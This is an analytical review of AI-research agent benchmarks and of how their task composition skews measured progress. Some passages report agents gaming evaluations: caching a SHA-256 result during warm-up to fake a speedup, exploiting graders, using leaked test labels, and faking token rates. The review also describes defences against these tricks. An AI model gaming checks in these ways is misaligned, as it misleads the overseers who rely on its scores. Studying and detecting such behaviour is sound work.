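The agent sees the paper and some clarifications from its authors, but not the rubric or the authors' code. It has to submit a script that regenerates the results, and the graders run it on a fresh machine so that the agent can't just type in the numbers. Starace and colleagues offer a cheaper version, Code-Dev, that grades only the code items and skips running the script.

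PaperBench also has an official five-paper subset. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), which tests a way of supplying agents with background knowledge, combines both ways of saving money because of limited funding. This leaves 590 items, 7% of the original total, and none of them checks whether an experiment ran. Two of the five papers are on language models, so that field's share rises from 25% to 40%, while vision's share falls from 35% to 20%. Two of the three agents in the study also had only one hour. Scores from this version and the full PaperBench measure rather different things.

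### Other suites

MLAgentBench is an older suite of 13 tasks, some taken from Kaggle and some made for the benchmark. The agent starts each task with a simple working solution, and the benchmark measures how often the agent improves on it by at least 10%. MLGym is an environment for both training and testing agents on machine learning tasks. A quarter of the tasks in AIRS-Bench involve molecules, which appear only occasionally in other suites.

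*FML-bench* divides its 18 tasks into ten research domains. Eight have two tasks each: generalization, data efficiency, representation learning, continual learning, causality, robustness, privacy and fairness. Unlearning (making a model forget particular data) and federated learning (training on data that stays with its owners) have one each. The suite is much narrower in the types of data it uses. Thirteen tasks use images, and 11 of those use versions of MNIST or CIFAR, which are long-used collections of tiny images. Only the unlearning task involves a language model. An agent that is good at training small image classifiers would have an advantage in most of the ten domains.

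FML-bench includes problems that MLE-bench's criteria discourage. It uses MNIST, which MLE-bench avoids, and the test data in its generalization tasks differ from the training data by design. Its scoring rule also limits how much each task can contribute. On most tasks, the score is the agent's improvement over the baseline, divided by the distance between the best and worst possible values. A perfect solution would therefore score 0.137 on an image task with a baseline accuracy of 86.3%, and 0.921 on another with a baseline of 7.9%.

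AutoLab has the least conventional mix. Of its 36 tasks, 15 are system optimization tasks, which ask the agent to speed up basic software such as sorting, compression and cryptography. Another 10 are puzzles that each depend on a single insight, and four involve GPU kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. Only seven are about developing models, including choosing training data, post-training with reinforcement learning, and making a finished model answer requests faster. A high AutoLab score is therefore mostly evidence of skill at performance engineering, which is useful in AI research but not specific to it.

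Xu and colleagues wanted realistic and varied tasks, and did not select them for difficulty. At least two experts other than the contributor reviewed each task, and the team had an AI agent look for ways to cheat the grader. The mix of tasks still depends on who contributed and what they had been working on. If more contributors had worked on robotics, for example, the suite would probably look quite different.

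AutoLab uses two scoring rules, and they treat expert-level work differently. Both give zero for the baseline. Where the metric has natural bounds, the score rises in a straight line and reaches one when the agent matches the expert's solution. For speed and similar measures, the rule is

s = ½ · log(b/m) / log(b/r),

where b is the baseline's running time, r is the expert's and m is the agent's. Matching the expert gives only one half. In one task, the agent has to speed up a step of a language model's computation, called attention, on an ordinary processor. The baseline takes about 750 milliseconds and the expert's version takes 100, which is 7.5 times faster. For a full score the agent must be another 7.5 times faster, at about 13 milliseconds. An agent that exactly equalled the experts on every task would therefore score higher on a suite with more of the bounded metrics.

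### Why curators choose these tasks

Cost explains a large part of this. One pass through MLE-bench takes 1,800 GPU hours. Starace and colleagues estimate that a 12-hour run of OpenAI's o1 on one paper costs $400 in model fees, or $8,000 for all 20 papers, and that grading by a language model adds $66 per paper. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on AutoLab's 36 tasks, and the whole evaluation cost about $100,000 in model fees.

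Benchmark makers limit these costs by keeping the experiments small. Xu and colleagues use small models and short training runs so that an agent can try several versions within the time limit. FML-bench limits each validation run to 40 minutes for the same reason. In MLE-bench, PaperBench, FML-bench and AutoLab, the agent's standard machine has at most one GPU. None of these four benchmarks tests whether an agent can manage a training run spread over many machines, although Chan and colleagues count this among the main activities of AI research. Small experiments also suit agents that work by trial and error. If each run took a week and cost a million dollars, choosing which experiment to run would matter much more.

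Automatic scoring makes large suites possible, but setting it up can take a lot of work. Starace and colleagues found that an expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt at a paper, so they built a model to do it. Each rubric took several weeks to write and review, and they had trouble training others to write good ones. This is a major reason PaperBench has only 20 papers. They argue that the hundreds of requirements per paper make up for the small number of papers, but adding requirements doesn't widen the range of research fields covered.

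A suite of open-ended tasks can be large if a model also judges the quality of the research. MLR-Bench, which Kirgis and colleagues include in their overview of evaluations, has 201 topics taken from workshops and uses language models to review complete papers. It is hard to know whether such a judge is right. Starace and colleagues could compare their grading model with human graders on thousands of narrow yes-or-no questions, but it is much harder to build a similar check for whether a new idea is any good.

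Curators also prefer tasks that already have human results. Kaggle's leaderboards provide these, often from hundreds or thousands of teams. METR had to recruit experts to spend eight hours on each RE-Bench environment. Starace and colleagues recruited eight people with doctoral training in machine learning but could cover only four papers. AutoLab has only one expert solution per task.

Relying on final leaderboards limits a benchmark to competitions that have ended. Some of MLE-bench's competitions date from 2013, and Starace and colleagues call many Kaggle competitions dated and relatively simple. OpenAI's researchers partly agree, noting that agents can use newer methods than the original competitors had and that models may have seen the winning solutions in training. To account for newer methods, they rated how complex each competition would be for an engineer working today, and they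 expect to revise the ratings as AI improves.

Benchmark developers generally acknowledge what their suites leave out. OpenAI's researchers concede that real AI research often involves finding the right data and metric, but they maintain that MLE-bench still covers several core skills, such as preparing large datasets, managing long training runs and debugging models that perform badly. They ask others to build tests closer to the daily work of researchers who train large language models. Xu and colleagues describe AutoLab as a benchmark for "measurable auto-research" rather than scientific discovery in the broadest sense.

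## Results by task type inside MLE-bench

MLE-bench is the only large suite with detailed published results by domain. *MLE-Bench* sorts the first runs, from 2024, into 19 problem categories. The most useful comparison is between two AIDE-based agents that differed only in their main language model. The overall medal rate rose from 8.7% with GPT-4o to 16.9% with o1-preview, but the rise was very uneven across categories.

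| Category | Competitions (estimated) | GPT-4o | o1-preview | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 27 | 8.7 ± 0.9% | 17.9 ± 1.8% | 9.2 |
| Text classification | 10 | 1.2 ± 0.6% | 11.7 ± 2.5% | 10.5 |
| Tabular | 9 | 18.8 ± 2.2% | 18.9 ± 3.3% | 0.1 |
| Audio classification | 3 | 19.8 ± 3.7% | 24.5 ± 6.0% | 4.7 |
| Image regression | 2 | 26.9 ± 5.1% | 60.0 ± 8.4% | 33.1 |
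| Sequence to sequence | 2 | 19.5 ± 4.5% | 45.7 ± 8.5% | 26.2 |
| Training language models | 2 | 9.1 ± 3.3% | 33.3 ± 8.0% | 24.2 |
| Image segmentation | – | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Object detection | – | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Fine-tuning large language models | – | 0% | 0% | 0 |

A suite of only the tabular competitions would have shown no progress between the two models, and it would not have distinguished o1-preview from much weaker agents. Llama 3.1 with AIDE won medals in only 3.0% of all attempts but in 17.5% of tabular attempts. GPT-4o with another scaffold, OpenHands, won medals in 4.4% of all attempts and 20.0% of tabular attempts. This is probably because nearly every agent could win medals in the same one or two tabular competitions and none could win medals in the rest.

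The tabular gain of 0.1 points has a standard error of about 4, so the true gain could be as large as 8 points, roughly the same as the overall rise. The gains in image and text classification are more certain, at more than four times their standard errors.

The standard errors also show that most rows cover only a few competitions. The formula √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of attempts, implies about 34 attempts for o1-preview's sequence-to-sequence result. The agent had about 16 attempts at each competition, so the result must cover two competitions. These are the English and Russian contests on writing out text as it would be read aloud, so a gain of 26 points is little evidence of progress on other tasks, such as translation. As with the headline score, the error bars exclude uncertainty from the choice of competitions.

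Image classification contributed about three of the 8.2 points in the headline gain, more than any other task type. Its own gain was only slightly above average, but it makes up more than a third of the competitions.

Another result from 2024 suggests that agents were winning medals with methods that needed fairly little compute. GPT-4o with AIDE had a medal rate of 8.7% with one GPU, 9.1% with none and 10.2% with two, and chance could explain these differences. The researchers read several logs from the two-GPU runs and found no attempt to use the second GPU. Although most of the suite consists of image tasks, the score at that time did not measure whether an agent could make good use of the hardware.

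### How far the weak domains have caught up

Medal rates are now about four times as high as o1-preview's. Disarray, the top entry on OpenAI's leaderboard, combined four models and reached 77.8% in February 2026, but its makers declare that it used leaked test labels. *ScienceFlow* (2026), a paper from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, reports that the best entry without such a declaration reached 64.4% and that its own agent averaged 70.2% over three runs. *Praxist* (Li, Murtadha et al., 2026) reports 80.0% for its own agent and 73.3% for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.8. Each *Praxist* figure comes from a single run through the suite, on stronger GPUs than the standard setup provides.

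*ScienceFlow* reports a result for each competition. The next table groups these results by Li and colleagues' categories, which are similar but not identical to the 2024 categories.

| Category | o1-preview (2024) | ScienceFlow (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 17.9% | 21 of 26 (81%) |
| Text classification | 11.7% | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Tabular | 18.9% | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| Audio classification | 24.5% | 4 of 4 |
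| Sequence to sequence | 45.7% | 2 of 2 |
| Training language models | 33.3% | 3 of 3 |
| Segmentation | 0% for images, 2.8% for 3D | 3 of 6 |

In ScienceFlow's figures, a competition counts as won if at least one of three runs earned a medal. This raises the total only slightly, since the tables mark 54 competitions as won and the individual runs won 54, 53 and 51.

In 2024, o1-preview scored about the same on tabular and image classification tasks. ScienceFlow now wins medals in four fifths of the image competitions but fewer than half of the tabular ones. Tabular results have improved, but a benchmark of only tabular tasks would have shown much slower progress than one of only image tasks, starting from about the same score. Chance may have contributed to this gap. If the 25 medals in these two categories had been distributed at random among the 35 competitions, the tabular group would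 have received four or fewer about one time in twenty.

Other agents show a similar but milder weakness. The agent in *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) won two of the four Lite competitions that OpenAI labels tabular, the same two as ScienceFlow. On taxi fares, its error was 3.24 on its own validation data and 6.55 on the test set, so its validation badly underestimated the error. Praxist won three of the four, including taxi fares.

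The table shows three wins in segmentation, up from zero, but this overstates the change. One win is in 3D object detection, which Li and colleagues group with segmentation, and the other two are in competitions with leaked answers. ScienceFlow won no medals for segmenting aircraft contrails, salt deposits or organs in abdominal scans. Praxist won a silver medal on the abdominal scans, scoring 0.87 to Claude Code's 0.63, so some current agents can do well on that task.

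Segmentation was also hard for the three agents (AIDE, ML-Master and R&D-Agent) that *ReX-MLE* (2025) independently tested on 20 medical-imaging challenges. It was their worst category. On tissue images, AIDE produced no valid submission and the other two had zero overlap with the correct regions. These agents are older than ScienceFlow and Praxist, so the result doesn't show how well the newest agents perform.

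Results have also improved in the other two categories that were at zero in 2024. ScienceFlow won a medal for detecting abnormalities in chest X-rays, but not for detecting signs of COVID-19. ScienceFlow, Praxist and Claude Code all won medals for predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, a task well suited to a fine-tuned language model.

Hardware now affects results too. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested their agent on 30 of the competitions. Its medal rate after 24 hours was 41.1% with one GPU and 57.8% with eight. *ScienceFlow* estimates from its records that a limit of one GPU would have reduced its agent's medal rate from 70.2% to 63.6%. Five of the six competitions the agent won with two GPUs use images, so the limit would have lowered its image results most and made its results on tables look less weak by comparison.

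### Crowded leaderboards and faulty competitions

Some of the difference between domains comes from where the medal thresholds are set. *MLZero* (2025) lists thresholds for many of the Lite competitions. On both text-rewriting tasks, the bronze threshold equals the median competitor's score to four decimal places. In the Tabular Playground competition of May 2022, all three medals require 0.9982, while the median is 0.9727. ScienceFlow scored 0.9882 there, the agent in *Why Solve It Twice?* 0.9963, Praxist 0.9968 and Claude Code 0.9980. All four scored well above the median, but none won a medal. A medal there would have raised ScienceFlow's medal rate on tabular tasks from 44% to 56%.

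Medals can also hide large differences among winners. ScienceFlow won its medal in 3D object detection with an average score of 0.06, while Claude Code scored 0.43 on the same task. On the 70 competitions where both Claude Code and Praxist have scores, Claude Code did better on 36 and Praxist on 33, with one tie. Praxist won more medals because its scores more often met a medal threshold, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

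OpenAI lists known problems with 11 of the 75 competitions:

- **Leaked answers:** Files in the gesture-recognition competition contain test labels. Files in the smartphone-positioning and kidney-segmentation competitions make a perfect or nearly perfect score trivial. In the competition on requests for free pizza, one field gives away the outcome, and OpenAI says the competition should be dropped.
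- **Crowded leaderboards:** These are the two Tabular Playground competitions and one on toxic comments.
- **Faulty data:** The speech-recognition test set has too many kinds of label and shares speakers with the training set. The competition on interactions between atoms lacks structures for the test molecules. The sample submission for catheter X-rays lacks some columns, and the checksums for the neutrino data don't match.

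Five of these 11 are among the nine tabular competitions, so the domain that seems to lag also has the most defects. Defects can make a competition harder, as missing molecular structures do, or easier, as the leak in smartphone positioning does for any agent that finds it.

Since April 2025, OpenAI has used a leaderboard column to mark entries whose makers say their agent used leaked labels. An unmarked entry may also have used them, since its makers may not have noticed or may not have disclosed it. OpenAI has postponed fixing the tasks until a second version of the suite, because changing them now would invalidate the existing entries.

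The four known leaks can't explain all of Disarray's lead. They could add at most 5.3 points on the full suite, where Disarray is 13.3 points ahead of the best unmarked entry. In the high-complexity tier, only the smartphone competition leaks, and it could account for at most 6.7 points of a lead of about 24. The rest may come from a stronger agent or from unreported leaks.

ScienceFlow shows little sign of having exploited the leaks in general. It won no medal in smartphone positioning, and it scored 0.77 on the pizza requests, where the leaked field would have allowed a perfect score of 1. But it won medals in both segmentation competitions that had leaks, and those medals are weak evidence of skill.

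Cheating becomes a larger problem when an agent makes many attempts and keeps the best. Li and colleagues rejected 90,423 of Praxist's attempts, nearly all for breaking their integrity rules. In nine competitions they discarded all the work behind the best result and substituted a clean attempt, which lowered the medal in four of them. After a separate screen for severe cheating, five of Claude Code's competitions went unscored. Two of the five, on gestures and pizza requests, are on OpenAI's list of leaks.

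### Memorized solutions and newer tools

A model that had seen the winning solutions in training could do well without being able to solve a new problem of the same kind. *MLE-Bench* tested GPT-4o for this in three ways.

MLE-bench measured how familiar the agent's base model was with each competition, using the average probability the model gave to each successive token in the competition's main page and five most popular discussion posts. The agent did not perform better on more familiar competitions. A second test used rewritten descriptions of all 75 competitions, with Kaggle's name, the competition's name and other unnecessary text removed. The medal rate was 8.4% with the new descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. A comparison of the agents' medal-winning code with the top 50 public notebooks for each competition found no plagiarism.

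These tests make wholesale copying unlikely but don't rule out subtler effects. The rewritten descriptions kept the names of files and columns. The molecule description, for example, still includes the name "scalar_coupling_constant", which a model that knew the competition could easily recognise. The standard errors are also consistent with a true drop of about two points, or a quarter of GPT-4o's score. A plagiarism detector can't identify a borrowed strategy that an agent has implemented in new code. The researchers make no guarantee for later models, which could have been trained on more public solutions, and they didn't report these tests by domain.

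An audit by Hambardzumyan and colleagues suggests that contamination can affect domains very differently. On AIRS-Bench, AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11 of 20 tasks. The researchers read the winning code and found that six of the wins were clean, all on molecules or forecasting, where the agent trained its models from scratch. The other five had problems ranging from direct access to test labels to an unfairly well-matched pretrained model. Every win on language or code had at least one such problem. AIRS-Bench is a different suite from MLE-bench, but both rely on public data, and the same pattern could make progress on language tasks look faster than it is.

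Agents also have better tools than many people on the leaderboards had. In a 2014 competition on filling in missing words, AIRA2 used RoBERTa, a pretrained language model from 2019, and finished ahead of every human entry. In a 2020 competition on museum images, it used two later image models and ranked at the 91st percentile. Pretrained models help a great deal with text and images. They probably help less with tables, where each dataset has its own columns, and this may be one reason agents have been slower to win medals on tabular tasks.

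If newer tools were the main explanation, though, older competitions should be clearly easier. ScienceFlow won 25 of the 30 competitions that its tables date to 2019 or earlier and 22 of the 30 from 2020 to 2022, a difference that could easily be chance. Results change more clearly after 2022. The 2024 agents struggled with these later competitions, and ScienceFlow won only one of the six that its tables date to 2023 or 2024. It also won two from 2024 that the tables leave undated, for a total of three out of eight.

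Memorization could explain this drop, since material about recent competitions has had less time to enter models' training data. Difficulty could also explain it, because five of the eight recent competitions are in the high-complexity tier. Within that tier, ScienceFlow won six of the ten older competitions and one of the five recent ones, but these numbers are too small to separate the two explanations. Task type may also matter, since two of the four recent high-complexity failures were segmentation problems.

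### How much a domain label explains

Of the 26 image-classification competitions, ScienceFlow won two of the six medical ones and 19 of the other 20. The agent would therefore look nearly perfect at image classification on a suite of plant and animal photographs, but poor on a suite of medical scans. Medicine may not be the cause, since three of the four medical failures are in the high-complexity tier, and the agent won five of seven medical competitions in other image categories.

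The labels also depend partly on judgment. OpenAI classifies a leaf identification competition as image classification, while *Why Solve It Twice?* classifies it as tabular, presumably because the data include measurements of each leaf. Moving one competition affects the results for a category of five much more than for a category of 26.

A single competition can dominate the medal count. *MLE-World* (2026) analyses 306 submissions from six versions of an agent on 17 competitions. One competition accounts for 17 of the 31 gold medals, and nine of the competitions produced no medals of any kind. The paper therefore bases its conclusions on the average percentile, which ranks the agent against the human entries. Hambardzumyan and colleagues prefer the same measure because it also captures improvements that fall short of a bronze medal. Upgini's *MLE-Bench Tabular Leaderboard* also replaces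 medals, using normalized scores to compare agents on tabular tasks only.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. On the 30-competition subset, CobraAgent won medals in 78.9% of attempts and AIRA2 in 72.2% after 24 hours, but AIRA2 had the higher average percentile (81.5 against 72.7). A breakdown by percentile would show whether agents are still improving in domains where they rarely win medals. Explaining why one domain is harder than another would require new competitions that vary the type of data while holding difficulty, age and the medal threshold roughly constant, since Kaggle's past contests weren't designed for that.

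## The same models on kernel, systems and model-training tasks

*Beyond Final Scores* compares domains more cleanly than MLE-bench allows by giving every model the same scaffold and the same amount of time on several kinds of task. In June and July 2026, Li and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan ran seven models, including Meituan's own LongCat-2.0, on AutoLab's 36 tasks. Every model worked in Claude Code and attempted each task three times, for a total of 756 runs.

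### Four kinds of task in AutoLab

The table shows each model's average over its three runs. The second column of scores is recalculated to give each of the four task families equal weight, however many tasks it has.

| Model | All 36 tasks | Equal family weights | Model development (7) | System optimization (15) | Puzzles (10) | CUDA kernels (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.785 | 0.675 | 0.852 | 0.617 |
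| GLM-5.2 | 0.682 | 0.655 | 0.641 | 0.622 | 0.881 | 0.476 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.663 | 0.645 | 0.623 | 0.584 | 0.879 | 0.493 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.652 | 0.635 | 0.645 | 0.590 | 0.816 | 0.490 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0.587 | 0.565 | 0.567 | 0.512 | 0.793 | 0.386 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 0.572 | 0.546 | 0.614 | 0.484 | 0.785 | 0.301 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.502 | 0.472 | 0.529 | 0.415 | 0.731 | 0.214 |

Equal weights leave the order of the models unchanged. Opus 4.7 leads in three families, and GLM-5.2 would overtake it only if puzzles had more than about 65% of the weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro is last in every family, so it would be last under any weighting. The order of the models in between is less certain. Gemini 3.1 Pro is second on model development, GLM-5.2 on system optimization and GPT-5.5 on kernels, but two of the three are ahead of the next model by only 0.004 or less.

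The mix of tasks has more effect on how far apart the models appear. The best and worst models differ by 0.403 on kernel tasks but by only 0.150 on puzzles.

Scores on system and model-development tasks can't be compared directly, because matching the expert earns 0.5 on a system or kernel task and 1 on a model-development task. Opus 4.7 scored above the expert's level on systems, at 0.675, and below it on model development, at 0.785. Xu and colleagues' results for each task show the same pattern for the older Claude Opus 4.6. In its best of three runs, it beat the expert on 11 of the 15 system tasks and two of the four kernel tasks, but on none of the seven model-development tasks. The comparison depends on how hard each expert tried, since the reference solution isn't necessarily the best possible.

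Some of the difference between models comes from reliability. On model development, Kimi's best runs average 0.806, close to Opus 4.7's 0.833, but its typical run scores only 0.567. Across all tasks, the gap between the strongest and weakest model is 0.237 for average runs and 0.122 for best runs, so a suite that counted only the best of several attempts would show much smaller differences between models.

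### Gains from one model version to the next

The AutoLab results also include a direct test of whether the task mix affects measured progress. Xu and colleagues ran older and newer versions of four Chinese models in the same scaffold, terminus-2, and the table shows the change in average score.

| Versions | All tasks | Model development | System optimization | Puzzles | CUDA kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
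| Kimi K2.5 to K2.6 | +0.06 | −0.04 | +0.15 | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| MiMo v2 Pro to v2.5 Pro | +0.08 | +0.12 | +0.05 | +0.19 | −0.09 |
| MiniMax M2.5 to M2.7 | +0.03 | +0.06 | +0.03 | −0.01 | +0.05 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus to 3.6 Plus | −0.10 | −0.03 | −0.10 | −0.11 | −0.25 |

Kimi would appear to have improved a lot on a suite of systems tasks, but not on a suite of kernel or model-development tasks. With three runs per task, the results are noisy, especially for kernels, where there are only four tasks, and the small declines may well be due to chance. Kimi's gain on systems tasks is probably too large to be explained by chance.

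Claude shows a similar pattern across the two AutoLab studies. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, the score barely changed on systems (0.67 to 0.675) or puzzles (0.85 to 0.852), but it rose from 0.63 to 0.785 on model development and from 0.38 to 0.617 on kernels. The headline gain is 0.06. Weighting the families equally gives a larger gain, 0.10, because the two families that improved most make up less than a third of AutoLab's tasks.

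This gain may come more from the scaffold than from the model, since the earlier study used terminus-2 and the later one used Claude Code. The same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.29 higher on model development and 0.27 higher on kernels in the later study.

The two groups disagree about how much scaffolds matter. Xu and colleagues found that Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.21 in one scaffold and 0.64 in another on the same 25 tasks. Li and colleagues tried three scaffolds with three newer models, and no model's average differed by more than about 0.06 from its Claude Code result. The findings probably differ because Li and colleagues' scaffolds are all mature coding tools, while Kimi's low score came from a lightweight scaffold. Its high score came from one that instructed the model to keep optimizing and not submit its first working version.

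### Why system tasks suit agents

In AutoLab's attention task, the agent starts with a working program. It changes the code, checks that the answers are still right, times the new version, and keeps it if it is faster. Opus 4.6 went through 44 of these rounds in about 40 minutes and cut the running time to 18 milliseconds, compared with 100 milliseconds for the expert's version.

A bad guess wastes only about a minute. A good change may halve the running time, a gain that random variation is unlikely to hide. The agent can also see from the correctness test at once when it has broken something. These conditions let an agent make steady progress even if most of its ideas are poor.

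Model development offers much less of this. In another AutoLab task, the agent chooses up to 5,000 training examples from a pool of 50,000, then fine-tunes a language model on them to improve how well it follows instructions. The agent has eight hours, and each attempt requires a training run. A better choice of data may raise accuracy by only a point or two. Most of the pool is useless or harmful because the model has already been trained to follow instructions.

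Li and colleagues measured where agents struggle in each family of tasks. On model development, nearly every change the agents made ran correctly (0.985 on a scale from 0 to 1), but they scored only 0.743 for keeping their best result and recovering from setbacks, compared with 0.924 on kernels. The gap may arise because noisy, expensive measurements make it hard to tell which changes helped, though the researchers didn't test that explanation directly. Kernels had the lowest score of any family, 0.370, for how quickly agents found a strong approach. Fast feedback therefore seems to help agents keep good results more than it helps them find a good approach.

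Persistence matters a great deal when each attempt uses few resources. Xu and colleagues found that an agent's persistence in measuring and revising predicted its final score better than the quality of its first attempt did. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 often submitted with most of their time unused, which largely explains their low ranks.

Many quick attempts can also make up for a lack of experience. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gave five agents sequences of related forecasting, tabular and synthetic problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. After a quarter of the time, agents that remembered earlier problems were 24 points ahead of agents without memory on a 100-point scale. By the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, because the agents without memory had mostly caught up by trial and error. An agent that could run only two or three experiments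 could not catch up this way.

*AI Research Preference Models* attributes the slower progress of research agents, compared with coding agents, to the resources needed to get feedback. Its method for choosing which experiments to run took about 15 hours to reach the score that the ordinary agent reached in 24.

### Solutions that exploit the measurement

An agent that keeps whatever lowers the measured time will sometimes find a flaw in the measurement. In one AutoLab task, the agent must speed up SHA-256, a standard function that turns a file into a short fingerprint. Gemini 3.1 Pro computed the fingerprint during the warm-up and returned the stored answer during the timed run. Its best score rose by 0.620, although the function was no faster.

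Li and colleagues examined each model's best of three solutions on each task, 252 in all. They judged that 16 exploited the evaluation, eight of them by GPT-5.5, and that only three contained a new method. The largest group, 111 solutions, combined several established techniques. There were enough exploits to affect a ranking. If, for illustration, cheating had added 0.3 to the score of each of those eight GPT-5.5 solutions, the model's best-run average would be 0.07 too high, and correcting it would drop GPT-5.5 from second place to fifth.

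AutoLab already had several defences against this. The final test uses inputs the agent has never seen, and on machine learning tasks a solution must pass a correctness check before its result counts. An agent that changes a protected file scores zero. When the team notices a new trick in the agents' logs, it repairs the grader and rechecks the affected tasks. *FML-bench* undoes any step that tampers with files outside the agent's permitted list.

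*InferenceBench* (2026) asks agents to make a language model answer requests faster. It adds an accuracy test and a second AI agent that inspects each run. In one run, the submitted server appeared to produce a token (a word or part of one) every 6.4 nanoseconds, which is physically implausible for a model of that size. The server still passed the accuracy test, with 122 correct answers against a threshold of 121.6. The inspecting agent caught this violation and ten others in 180 runs. Human auditors checked 50 runs and found that the agent had missed one violation and made no false accusations.

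### Six scaffolds on FML-bench

The main experiment in *FML-bench* reverses the AutoLab comparison by holding the model fixed and varying the scaffold. Six agents, all running GPT-5.4, attempted each of the 18 tasks three times. The table shows their average scores for improvement over the baseline in each research domain.

| Domain | AI Scientist v1 | AI Scientist v2 | AIDE | AIRA | Autoresearch | OpenEvolve |
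|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Data efficiency | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Representation learning | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Continual learning | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Causality | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Robustness | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
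| Privacy | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Fairness | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Unlearning | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Federated learning | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| All 18 tasks | 0.132 | 0.193 | 0.178 | 0.132 | 0.192 | 0.151 |

Five of the six agents come first in at least one domain, often by a tiny margin. Weighting the ten domains equally does not change the overall ranking. The agents differ most on privacy, almost entirely because of one of its two tasks, on which three agents gained 0.48 to 0.58 and the other three gained 0.03 or less. Without that task, OpenEvolve would tie with AIDE. The single unlearning task affects the level of the scores even more, accounting for 26% to 41% of each agent's total.

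Of the two leading agents, Autoresearch keeps a change only if it immediately improves the result, while AI Scientist v2 explores a tree of alternatives. Autoresearch came first on the nine tasks where improvements were easy to find, with an average of 0.349. On the other nine it averaged 0.035 and came sixth of seven agents, including one the researchers built to switch between the two approaches. The researchers sorted the tasks using the agents' results, so the split partly reflects what these agents found. Still, it suggests that a suite full of tasks with easy improvements would make simple trial and error look better than it is.

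### RE-Bench and Anthropic's internal tasks

Time limits can change a comparison as much as domains do. In METR's 2024 RE-Bench experiments, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours per environment. With eight hours, the humans were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. An agent also wrote a faster GPU kernel than any of the human experts. These agents are now very old, but the pattern fits the advantage they get from making quick, cheap attempts.

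Anthropic's internal research suite has a similar range of tasks. The tables of contents in three of its system cards (for a May 2025 release, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5) list the same six: kernels, time-series forecasting, text-based reinforcement learning, language-model training, the quadruped task and a "novel compiler". *Section 2*, part of an independent digest of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, gives scores for five of them.

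| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel, best speedup | 252× | 190× | 399× |
| Forecasting, error (lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 |
| Language-model training, average speedup | 17× | 34× | 52× |
| Quadruped, highest score | 19.48 | 20.96 | 30.87 |
| Novel compiler, pass rate | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% |

Opus 4.6 doubled Opus 4.5's speedup in language-model training and did slightly better on the quadruped task, but it did worse on the other three tasks. The kernel figure is a single best result, so some of the decline there could be due to luck. Mythos Preview improved on both predecessors in every row, so it ranks first however the tasks are weighted.

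According to the digest, Mythos Preview exceeded the best human performance on all the automated tasks, and the suite is now saturated. Some scores could still rise, because a speedup has no fixed maximum, but they no longer help Anthropic decide whether a model has reached the company's threshold for automating research. According to the digest's *Overview* page, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached it, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

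### Training a language model for a purpose

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested a single domain in more depth. The task works like PostTrainBench Lite, but the agent has ten hours instead of five, with four small models to train and seven target benchmarks. The table compares the models as the agents received them, the same models with a few worked examples in the prompt, the versions trained by Claude Opus 4.6, and the official versions that the models' makers trained to follow instructions.

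| Target | As received | With examples | Opus 4.6 | Official versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Python coding | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
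| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Opus 4.6 had the highest average of any agent, but its results were very uneven. It came close to the official versions on function calling, where a model must write a correctly formatted request to another program. On most other targets, ten hours of training did about as well as, or worse than, putting a few examples in the prompt.

The headline score gives more weight to targets where official training produced smaller gains, so function calling gets only about 7% of the weight, but it accounts for more than a third of Opus 4.6's gain over the models as received. Without function calling, and with the other weights rescaled, the best agent, GPT-5.4, scores about 19.4, the same as the untrained models prompted with examples. In this first set of results, the agents' whole advantage over a simple prompt therefore came from function calling,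 one of the seven targets.

Measured progress was just as uneven. Between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the result on function calling rose from 1.8 to 75.9, while Python coding rose from 23.0 to 24.7.

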